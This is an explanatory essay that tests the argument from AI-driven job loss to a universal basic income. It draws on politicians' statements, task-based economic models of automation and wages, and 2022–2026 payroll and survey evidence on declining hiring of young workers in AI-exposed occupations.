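# Automation and unconditional income support: what the job-displacement argument does and does not establish

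## The argument from job loss to a basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no means test and no work requirement. One common argument for it is that if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much paid work, people will need an income that does not come from a job. Technology executives, politicians and campaigners made this argument often in 2026, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

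### Terms

A universal payment goes to everyone, rich or poor, in work or out of it, while an unconditional payment doesn't require recipients to work, look for work or train. A government could choose one without the other. In the 1990s, for example, the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" for every adult who works, studies, cares for relatives or volunteers, which would reach almost everybody but still carry a condition.

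A government could also provide a guaranteed income, which is a regular unconditional payment to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Most trials that the press describes as tests of universal basic income are trials of a guaranteed income. One of them, backed by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, paid between $50 and $1,000 a month to more than 3,000 people, all with low incomes, according to TechSpot.

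A negative income tax pays the most to people with no income and less as income rises. Suppose the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone who earns $10,000 then gets $7,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000. Recipients do not have to look for work. A UBI with suitable taxes can leave every household with the same final income as a negative income tax, even though the negative income tax looks much narrower.

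Supporters disagree about how large a payment must be to count as a UBI. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the political philosopher Karl Widerquist explains that some leave size out of the definition, while others require enough to cover basic needs. Widerquist takes "basic" to mean a base to which people can add private income. People who live on the UBI alone then have the lowest income in the country, but it is above zero.

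A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. This definition covers jobs lost to AI, imports or recessions, so a government can help displaced workers without first establishing that AI caused their job loss.

### Earlier versions of the worry

In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes made famous the phrase "technological unemployment", which he used for unemployment that arises because employers find ways to save labour faster than new uses for it appear. He expected it to be a passing phase on the way to a fifteen-hour working week. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computer-controlled machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and asked for a guaranteed income as a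 right. A national commission on automation answered in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs, not work, though its members also wanted Congress to study a minimum income. By then Milton Friedman had proposed a negative income tax as a simpler way to relieve poverty. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, so the committee was wrong about the next five years.

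### The six steps

The present argument has the same shape as the one of 1964. Set out in full, it runs:

1. AI will do much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Employers will therefore want less human labour overall.
3. The people affected will not recover their incomes through new jobs.
4. Society should make up the loss.
5. An unconditional payment to everyone is the best way to do that.
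6. Governments can afford it.

Steps 1 to 3 are forecasts, and evidence on technology, wages and employment can support or undermine them. Step 4 is a moral claim. Data on the size of the loss affect its urgency, but someone who thinks workers should bear market risks themselves need not change their mind if the losses are large. Step 5 concerns policy design. It depends partly on facts, such as how many recipients would stop working, and partly on whether people who could work but prefer not to have a claim on the taxes of people who work. Step 6 is mostly a question of public finance, and the answer depends heavily on the size of the payment.

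Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it holds. AI may do a large part of today's tasks while employers still want as many people as before, because lower costs bring in more customers or new kinds of work appear. Demand for labour can also fall without a rise in unemployment, if employers keep the same number of people at lower wages. Widerquist thinks something close to this has already happened. He points out that after half a century of automation, American unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, but salaries have stagnated and most of the gains have gone to the richest.

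Workers can also suffer lasting losses when total demand for labour has not fallen. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. A 55-year-old bank clerk whose job disappeared might still never earn the old salary again, because the new jobs require other skills or are in other towns. Nahles's forecast is a reason to help displaced workers, but it does not support the idea that work is running out.

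The largest gap in the argument is the step from compensating people who lose their jobs to paying everyone. If ten of a country's 100 adults lose their jobs to AI, a UBI sends 90 of its 100 payments to people who lost nothing. The government can tax the money back from those 90, but supporters still have to explain why it should pay them at all when it could pay only the ten.

Dropping the work requirement needs a separate defence. The ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger also worries about record productivity without jobs and wants new taxes in response, but he calls for a conditional basic income, according to the University of Lucerne's *Interview With Peter G. Kirchschlaeger* (2026).

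### A cushion, a replacement for wages, or a share in the gains

People who argue for a basic income because of AI have at least three purposes in mind for the money, and evidence that would justify one may be irrelevant to another.

Some people want a basic income as temporary support because they expect AI to destroy jobs faster than workers can move into new ones. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Jason Stockwood, a British minister, called early in 2026 for a UBI to cushion AI-related job losses. In March, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister and a member of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), told the Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung that a UBI could be part of the answer to disruption in the labour market. He also said that people need purposeful activity and "can't simply stay at home watching videos endlessly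 without going mad", as translated in osna.fm's *Germany's Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses*.

By October Wildberger had become more careful. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, a news agency report on an interview in the Tagesspiegel, reports that he dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept closely. He expected more employment in the long run, in different jobs from today's. He said companies growing with AI were currently adding staff, but would not guarantee that this would last. He also wanted to tax AI revenue, but to spend the money on retraining and rebuilding the labour market. On 1 December he forecast strong growth and new jobs under certain conditions, according to *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

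At the German government's digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked Friedrich Merz, the chancellor and leader of the CDU, whether Germany would need a basic income if AI eliminated jobs. The expected answer was no, which was also the party's official position. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, Merz replied that he had always been reserved on the subject and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change working life so fundamentally that many of these questions would need thought in the coming years. The newspaper took this as a hint of sympathy. Mureithi, who writes for the Basic Income Earth Network, an association of researchers and advocates, took it as an admission that the idea deserves serious consideration. Merz did not promise any payment, though some headlines suggest he said more than he did.

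If a UBI is meant to cushion workers through a transition, the case for it depends on how much displaced workers lose and for how long. It doesn't require showing that human labour is becoming worthless. But a transition is temporary and affects only some workers, so advocates have to explain why the UBI should be permanent and go to everyone. Wildberger's October plan would meet the same need with a tax on AI and no basic income.

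A much larger claim is that a basic income should replace wages once human labour has little market value. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, holds the most sweeping version of this view and expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. On 17 April 2026 he posted on X that a "universal high income", paid in cheques from the federal government, was "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*). That sentence gives no reason why a remedy for unemployment should be paid to everyone. The Washington Times (2026) described the proposal as payments to Americans displaced by AI, which would be a far smaller programme.

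Musk added that machines would produce goods so far in excess of the new money that prices would not rise. Widerquist calls this possible but wishful, and thinks governments would probably have to tax wealthier people to limit how much they spend. Pratyush Rai, who runs Merlin AI, objected that people with equally high cheques would compete for the same houses, land and schools. Widerquist regards "universal high income" as just a new name for a large UBI.

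Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots* (2015), also argues from the decline of wages. He told Al Jazeera that if jobs stop putting purchasing power into consumers' hands, something else must do it (reported in Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, states the claim more cautiously. He writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary if displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor" (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He expects a significant fraction of the labour force to need it and names UBI as one possible mechanism, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

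The argument depends on a lasting fall in demand for labour across the whole economy. If that happened, the usual alternatives to a basic income would be much less useful. Unemployment insurance is generally funded from payrolls and designed for people who will find another job, and retraining only helps if there is a job to train for. Requiring people to look for work would achieve little if there was no work to find. The case for an unconditional payment is therefore strongest in this scenario. The payment would also cost the most, since replacing a middle-class salary takes several times more money than keeping someone out of poverty.

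Others see a basic income as everyone's share in the gains from AI. Altman has moved in this direction. He took up UBI in 2016, and by 2024 he was suggesting "universal basic compute", under which each person would own a share of advanced AI's computing capacity and could use it, sell it or give it away. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that on 30 April 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had. Altman thought fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he now prefers computing capacity or public wealth funds that give citizens an ownership stake. Mureithi also prefers to see a basic income as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates rather than as compensation for lost jobs.

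Andrew Yang combined several of these ideas when he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. He warned that automation would take the jobs of truck drivers and shop workers, and proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult. That would soften the loss of a job but would not replace most wages. He planned to cover much of the cost with a value-added tax that reached technology companies. Fox Business also quotes Yang's response to Musk's post: "It's clear that AI will wind up funding universal income."

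Citizens could claim a dividend from AI's gains even at full employment. The relevant evidence is about who receives the income that AI generates, whether workers, through the labour share (the part of national income that goes to them), or the owners of capital. A dividend would rise and fall with profits rather than need, so it might be small in years when many people were out of work. The gains could also be shared through services instead of cash. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary whom Knight quotes, suggests wealth taxes to fund childcare, care of the elderly and healthcare.

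### Replies to the six steps

Critics have an answer to each step, here in the same order:

1. AI exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people use it for, does not measure job loss, because a worker can hand over many tasks and keep the job.
2. New work has so far made up for the work that machines took over, and Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to the Indian finance ministry, expects the same of AI, while Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*, counters that this ends once machines do the new tasks more cheaply as well.
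3. Many displaced workers find another job at lower pay, so they have lost part of an income and not the whole of it.
4. People also lose their livelihoods to imports, illness and changes of fashion, and it is not obvious why a job lost to a machine should give a stronger claim on public money.
5. Insurance, retraining and public jobs put the money where the losses are, and a job provides things that a payment does not.
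6. Sanyal thinks that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it, and the experts whom Kipper (2026), in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, interviewed warn that a tax on AI would burden medium-sized firms and make Germany less competitive.

Some supporters of a basic income also dislike the argument. Widerquist thinks a UBI is overdue because of low pay, inequality and insecure work, and that people who would wait for robots to take all the jobs misunderstand the reasons for it. If he is right, a labour market that stayed healthy despite AI would not be an argument against a UBI.

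## When automation lowers the demand for human labour

Machines have taken over work for more than two centuries, while wages in industrial countries have risen many times over. So even if AI does much of today's work (step 1), employers won't necessarily want less labour (step 2). Economists usually study the link with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the 2010s, which treats production as a set of tasks.

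### Three effects of automating a task

A mortgage lender has to collect documents, check the applicant's income, value the house, decide on the loan and explain the terms. People can do all of these tasks and machines can do some of them. In the model, the lender gives each task to whichever can do it for less. Automation happens when machines become capable or cheap enough for the lender to move a task from workers to capital, which here includes software and the computers that run it.

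The displacement effect is the direct loss to workers when the money the lender used to pay them for the task goes to the owners of the machines instead. The productivity effect raises demand for labour. Because the task costs less, the lender can charge less, and customers either take out more mortgages or have more to spend on other things. Supplying these extra mortgages and other purchases takes more labour in the tasks that machines can't do.

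Which effect is larger depends on how much money the machine saves. Suppose the lender pays $50,000 a year in wages for income checks. If software does them for $49,000, workers lose $50,000 and only $1,000 is left to spend elsewhere. If software does them for $5,000, workers lose the same amount, but $45,000 is left to spend elsewhere. The first case, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, is worse for labour.

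Automation can also be accompanied by new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, someone may have to review the applications that the software rejects. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, this "reinstatement effect" always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share. Using data on American industries, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, write that these estimates imply that new tasks made up for about half of the work that machines took over.

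### Total wages, output and the labour share

Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share. In logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when the changes are small, this gives:

change in total wages = change in output + change in labour share

The identity is true by definition, so it can't predict anything, but it shows how large one change must be to outweigh the other. Say output is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so workers receive 60. AI then raises output by 10 per cent, to 110, while the labour share falls to 54 per cent. Workers now receive 59.4, which is 1 per cent less than before. (In logs, 0.095 minus 0.105 is about -0.01.)

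A small change would reverse this result. Total wages would have risen if output had grown by a little over 11.1 per cent. They would also have risen with output still at 110 if new tasks had raised the labour share from 54 to just over 54.5 per cent. If new tasks had restored half of the lost six points, the share would be 57 per cent and total wages would be 4.5 per cent higher than at the start.

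Korinek and colleagues apply the same identity to three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, to which they attach no probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Together, these changes leave total wages about where they would have been without AI. But wages in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher, largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

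Whether automation lowers the average wage also depends on how fast the economy can add machines. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, all the gains from automation eventually go to workers. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and keep part of the gains. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 12 per cent of the economy's work by 2030, at about 36 per cent lower cost. The average wage would rise by 5.5 per cent if the return on capital stayed the same, but it rises by only 1.9 per cent because the return increases.

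Here they assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the rental price of capital. By their approximate formula, the average wage in this scenario would fall if the response were below about 1.3 per cent. They acknowledge that 3 per cent is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that AI needs mostly computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build and can draw on investors around the world. The forecast of rising wages therefore depends on how quickly data centres are built as well as on what AI can do.

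### From tasks to jobs

Most jobs contain many tasks, and a firm that automates one of them still needs somebody for the rest. Suppose an agency's translators spend 40 per cent of the working day on first drafts, and the agency gives all the drafting to AI. Each page now takes 60 per cent as much human time as before. If the agency sells the same number of pages, it needs 40 per cent fewer translators. If lower prices bring in 20 per cent more orders, it needs 28 per cent fewer. It would have to sell 67 per cent more pages to keep all its translators.

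A lower price increases sales much more for some products than for others. A 2026 opinion piece from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, retells the economic journalist Henry Hazlitt's example of cotton. When Richard Arkwright invented his spinning machinery, England had 5,200 spinners and 2,700 weavers. Twenty-seven years later, about 320,000 people made cotton textiles, because many more people bought cloth once it was cheap.

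Cheaper output saved jobs in cotton but not in farming, because people don't eat several times as much when food gets cheaper. American farms employed 11.1 million people in 1900 and 3.4 million in 1980, according to the same piece, though the labour force had more than tripled. Cheaper output didn't save American factory jobs either. Factories nearly doubled their output in the forty years after 1979 but cut their jobs by a third. The people who left farming and manufacturing, or their children, mostly found work in other industries.

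Automation also changes the work that remains. If AI takes over the easy parts of an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise and may pay better. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do what is left, and pay falls.

### New work and the lump-of-labour objection

Economists often reply that forecasts of mass unemployment commit the "lump of labour" fallacy, which is to assume that the amount of work is fixed, so that people must lose any work a machine takes over. The Hoover piece argues from history that nobody in 1900 could have listed the factory jobs that would replace farm work, and nobody in 1979 could have listed the service jobs that would replace factory work. New jobs appeared in both cases, and predictions that they would not were wrong every time.

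The best measurements of new work support part of this. *New Frontiers* (David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, 2024) compared the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has kept since 1940 and matched occupations to the text of patents. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Up to 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but afterwards it was mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Inventions that made an occupation's output more useful led to new work and raised demand for labour, while inventions that automated its tasks lowered demand. The harm from the automating inventions grew after 1980, but the benefit from the others did not. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings from industry data and suggests that new work does not automatically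 appear fast enough to replace the old.

The objection also doesn't apply to arguments based on the task model, because that model doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. Total wages can still fall in it, as in the example above. New work helps workers only if people can do it better or more cheaply than machines. Tractors couldn't assemble cars, so factory work met this condition in 1900.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains why new jobs might stop replacing the human work lost to automation. It divides jobs into elementary mental operations, such as recalling a fact, judging a result or deciding whether to try again. New jobs combine these operations in new ways. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, but people already knew how to define an output, read it and evaluate it. If machines could perform every elementary operation, they could also do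 jobs that nobody has thought of yet. The historical record can't settle whether that will happen, because no earlier machine came close to performing them all. The Hoover piece concedes that AI could be an exception to the historical pattern.

### If machines could do every task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do every task that people can. Korinek and Suh examine what happens to wages as AI approaches that point. They rank tasks by how much computing power ("compute") a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do more complex tasks over time. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another, just as extra bricklayers can't make up for a missing electrician.

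As long as there are enough tasks that only people can do, labour is scarce and earns more than machines do. Once automation passes a certain point, there are too many workers for those tasks. Some of them have to do tasks that machines can also do, and then a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. Korinek and Suh call this a collapse in wages, though wages don't reach zero.

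The point comes when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K+L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured in units that can do equal amounts of work. That fraction is half if there is as much capital as labour, and 10/11, or 91 per cent, if there is ten times as much. In the paper's illustration of the second case, wages rise faster and faster for decades until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85 per cent, so the earlier rise would not have helped anyone predict the drop.

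Automation also makes it profitable to build more machines, and more machines make labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the growth of capital. In one version of the model there are always some tasks left for people, but machines take over a constant fraction of them each year. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

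| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Grow by 2 per cent a year | Settles at about 57 per cent |
| 12 per cent | Grow by 12 per cent a year | Falls towards zero |
| More than 18 per cent | Fall to what a machine would earn and stay there | Falls towards zero |

In the 12 per cent case, output grows by 18 per cent a year, so workers rapidly become richer even as their share of income vanishes. The claim in the March 2024 text of the paper that the labour share goes to one in this case must be a slip, since wages grow more slowly than output and the number of workers is constant. The figures illustrate the mechanism but are poor forecasts, because the households in the model end up saving 56 per cent of output, far more than real ones do.

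In a later abstract, Korinek and Suh write that if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work and wages may rise forever. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse however much people save. When they assume full automation within five years, wages collapse after about three. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. In that case, wages collapse at first but recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

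The fixed supply of land and minerals makes the outlook worse. If 10 per cent of income goes to these resources, wages in the slow scenario peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the more optimistic-sounding conclusion that wages settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough compute and that compute keeps growing without limit. If an hour of a plumber's work would take compute that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, the plumber's hour is worth $40, because hiring the plumber frees that compute for other uses. Output keeps growing with compute but wages don't, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

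He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, provided that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If they did, workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as people did before and earn the old wages. That would raise total output, which no such move can do in an efficient economy, so total wages must already be at least that high. If production in the zone also needs land or energy, the workers have to outbid the AI economy for them, and total wages can fall. Restrepo thinks they would not fall by much, because AI would help to expand the supply.

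This is more compatible with Korinek and Suh than it seems. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no compute at all, and in Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages collapse to exactly what workers would earn if nothing had been automated. Wages could rise far above that level during decades of partial automation and then fall back to it without violating Restrepo's guarantee. The guarantee is that workers won't end up poorer than in a world without computers, which is much weaker than a guarantee against pay cuts. It also covers only the sum of wages, so some groups can lose heavily. When better algorithms suddenly let AI do the last task that needed a particular skill, people with that skill lose their scarcity premium at once.

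The labour share could take a long time to fall on Restrepo's figures. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and one human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers, and labour's share becomes negligible only once that ratio has reversed. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54.

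### Why some demand for labour could last

If AI can do everything except one essential task, the people who do that task limit how much can be produced, and their pay can rise very high. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), shows how the division of income depends on whether AI still needs people. As long as AI is only a tool that people must direct, more AI makes human thinking the scarce input. The share of income that goes to AI then shrinks towards zero, and workers and the owners of physical capital divide the rest. If AI can do all essential tasks alone, it replaces human thinking, and labour's share of income falls. The scarce input is then the equipment that AI runs on, such as computers and robots, and its owners receive most of the income.

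So bottlenecks protect workers only until they are automated. Restrepo argues that a growing economy would eventually automate all of them, because the price of that work would rise until it was worth using almost any amount of compute to do it. People would be left with what he calls supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples include crafts, hospitality and design. Such work could provide stable jobs, but employers would switch to AI if pay rose above the cost of the compute.

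Some customers want a person to serve them. The Hoover Institution piece cites the economist Alex Imas on Starbucks, which has long been able to automate its shops but is pulling back from automation because its chief executive found that customers missed the personal touch. Societies may also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible.

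Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive much better machines. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour, or would refuse a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. In his model, the human touch only adds to the compute that AI needs. That seems right for diagnosis, where people want the result. It is less convincing for a wedding speech or a football match, where the audience cares that a person is doing it and no amount of compute makes up for that. If people spent a growing share of their income on such things, the ceiling on wages would not apply, though nobody knows how many workers these activities could employ.

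The argument from comparative advantage is that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Compute used for one job can't be used for another at the same time, so it makes economic sense to leave some jobs to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this idea. Restrepo accepts that comparative advantage keeps wages above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that wages would cover rent and food, or that any kind of work would be left entirely to people. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price. AI would be the large country, and its costs would determine what human work is worth.

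### What each version of the argument needs

The case for a basic income as a temporary cushion depends least on a fall in the overall demand for human labour. In the extreme scenario for 2030, total wages barely change, yet cognitive workers suffer mass unemployment. But their unemployment is a weak reason to pay a basic income to electricians, whose wages rise by a third in the same scenario.

The case for permanently replacing wages requires a lasting fall in earnings. In these models, that happens if automation keeps outpacing the growth of capital, if machines master every task, or if land and other fixed resources hold the economy back. If earnings recover after a burst of automation, replacing wages would be justified only for some years. The fall must also leave people with too little to live on. The models can't show whether it would, because they measure the lowest wage by what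 a machine earns, not the cost of living.

The argument for a dividend requires only that the labour share falls, as it does in the 12 per cent case even while wages rise quickly. But a falling labour share increases inequality only if some people own much more capital than others. If everyone owned the same amount, they would receive more of their income as profits and less as pay. Ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues report 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

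## What AI has done to employment so far

The models allow for anything from rising wages to a collapse, and only evidence from the labour market can show which is closer to the truth. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, American unemployment is low. The official rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.1 per cent in October (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

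Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because 178,000 people left the labour force, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. But AI is only one of many things that affect these figures. To isolate its effect, researchers compare people whose work AI can do with people whose work it can't.

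### Payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University make this comparison with records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. They first published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

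Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure AI exposure with task ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues average the scores for each occupation and sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

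They find no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. (Firms that survive tend to grow faster than the economy, so both figures are probably on the high side.)

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, there were now 89, when there would have been 110 if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations. 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, and this shortfall is the study's best-known result.

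Almost half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment among young workers fell by only 1.9 per cent, so the gap does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. But it has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025, by the same measure. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable shortfall.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Separation rates, which count both resignations and dismissals, have fallen since 2022. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A wave of layoffs would have pushed them up. Someone who would have started in customer support in 2022 but can't get in now has not lost a job, so they are not a displaced worker, and unemployment insurance generally doesn't help them.

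How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes an index that links conversations with its model Claude to occupational tasks and separates automating use, in which the user hands over the task, from collaborative use, in which the user works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with total use, in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automating use, while collaborative use had no clear association with growth. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was about 2.4 points higher for each standard deviation of additional collaborative use.

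One possible reason is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what beginners have to offer. Experienced workers also know things they learned through practice. Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

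### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Their estimates shrink most when they account for education. Without adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. In the sample of firms that begins in 2021, the adjusted difference is 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

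Which figure is better depends on why adjusting for education changes the estimate. If the pandemic left a cohort of students less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer graduates even without AI, and the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, so poorly prepared graduates can't explain all of it.

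Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had also diverged before ChatGPT. Office work held up well in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The decline continued for more than three years afterwards, which a return to normal would not explain.

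*What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, questions whether the timing fits AI as the cause. Two studies find that hiring began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before the release of ChatGPT, when AI models could do little. In the ADP data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the results. That adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is hard to attribute to the Federal Reserve's increases.

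Remote work may also help explain the fall in junior hiring, since beginners learn less on the job when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) find, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

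It is also unclear how well the ADP figures represent the whole country, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The comparable ADP figure is 13.2 points. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of this difference. Young people whom large firms no longer hire may also be finding work in small firms that ADP's sample misses, in which case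 the ADP shortfall would overstate how much work they have lost.

The adjustments reduce the gap but don't remove it, and none of the rival explanations accounts well for its continued growth. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, though nobody has established how large a part.

### Why other studies find less

Unemployment figures show no sign of large job losses from AI. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were causing large job losses, the rate should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers.

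Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic came to a similar conclusion in March 2026 with another measure of exposure. They found that the difference in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They count a task only if people use Claude for it at work, and give full weight to automated use and half weight to collaborative use. By this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, with 75 per cent of their tasks covered. Occupations that together employ 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

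These findings fit the payroll study better than they seem to, because unemployment rates by occupation are a poor way to detect a fall in the hiring of beginners. Atkinson and Yamco's analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, gives the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. The official household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. If the graduate last worked in a café, the survey records an unemployed café worker, and programmers' unemployment doesn't rise. If the graduate stops looking for work and goes back to university, the survey doesn't count them as unemployed.

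Atkinson and Yamco therefore looked at how people move in and out of work. They found no increase in young people moving from exposed occupations into unemployment. But the chance that young people entering the labour force would go straight into an exposed job fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. Massenkoff and McCrory also found that young people were starting exposed jobs less often, with a decline of 14 per cent compared with 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. Both studies use the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, so two separate sources of American data, that survey and ADP's payrolls, point to weaker hiring of beginners. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if every missing young worker had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate in September 2025 would have been only 0.1 percentage points higher.

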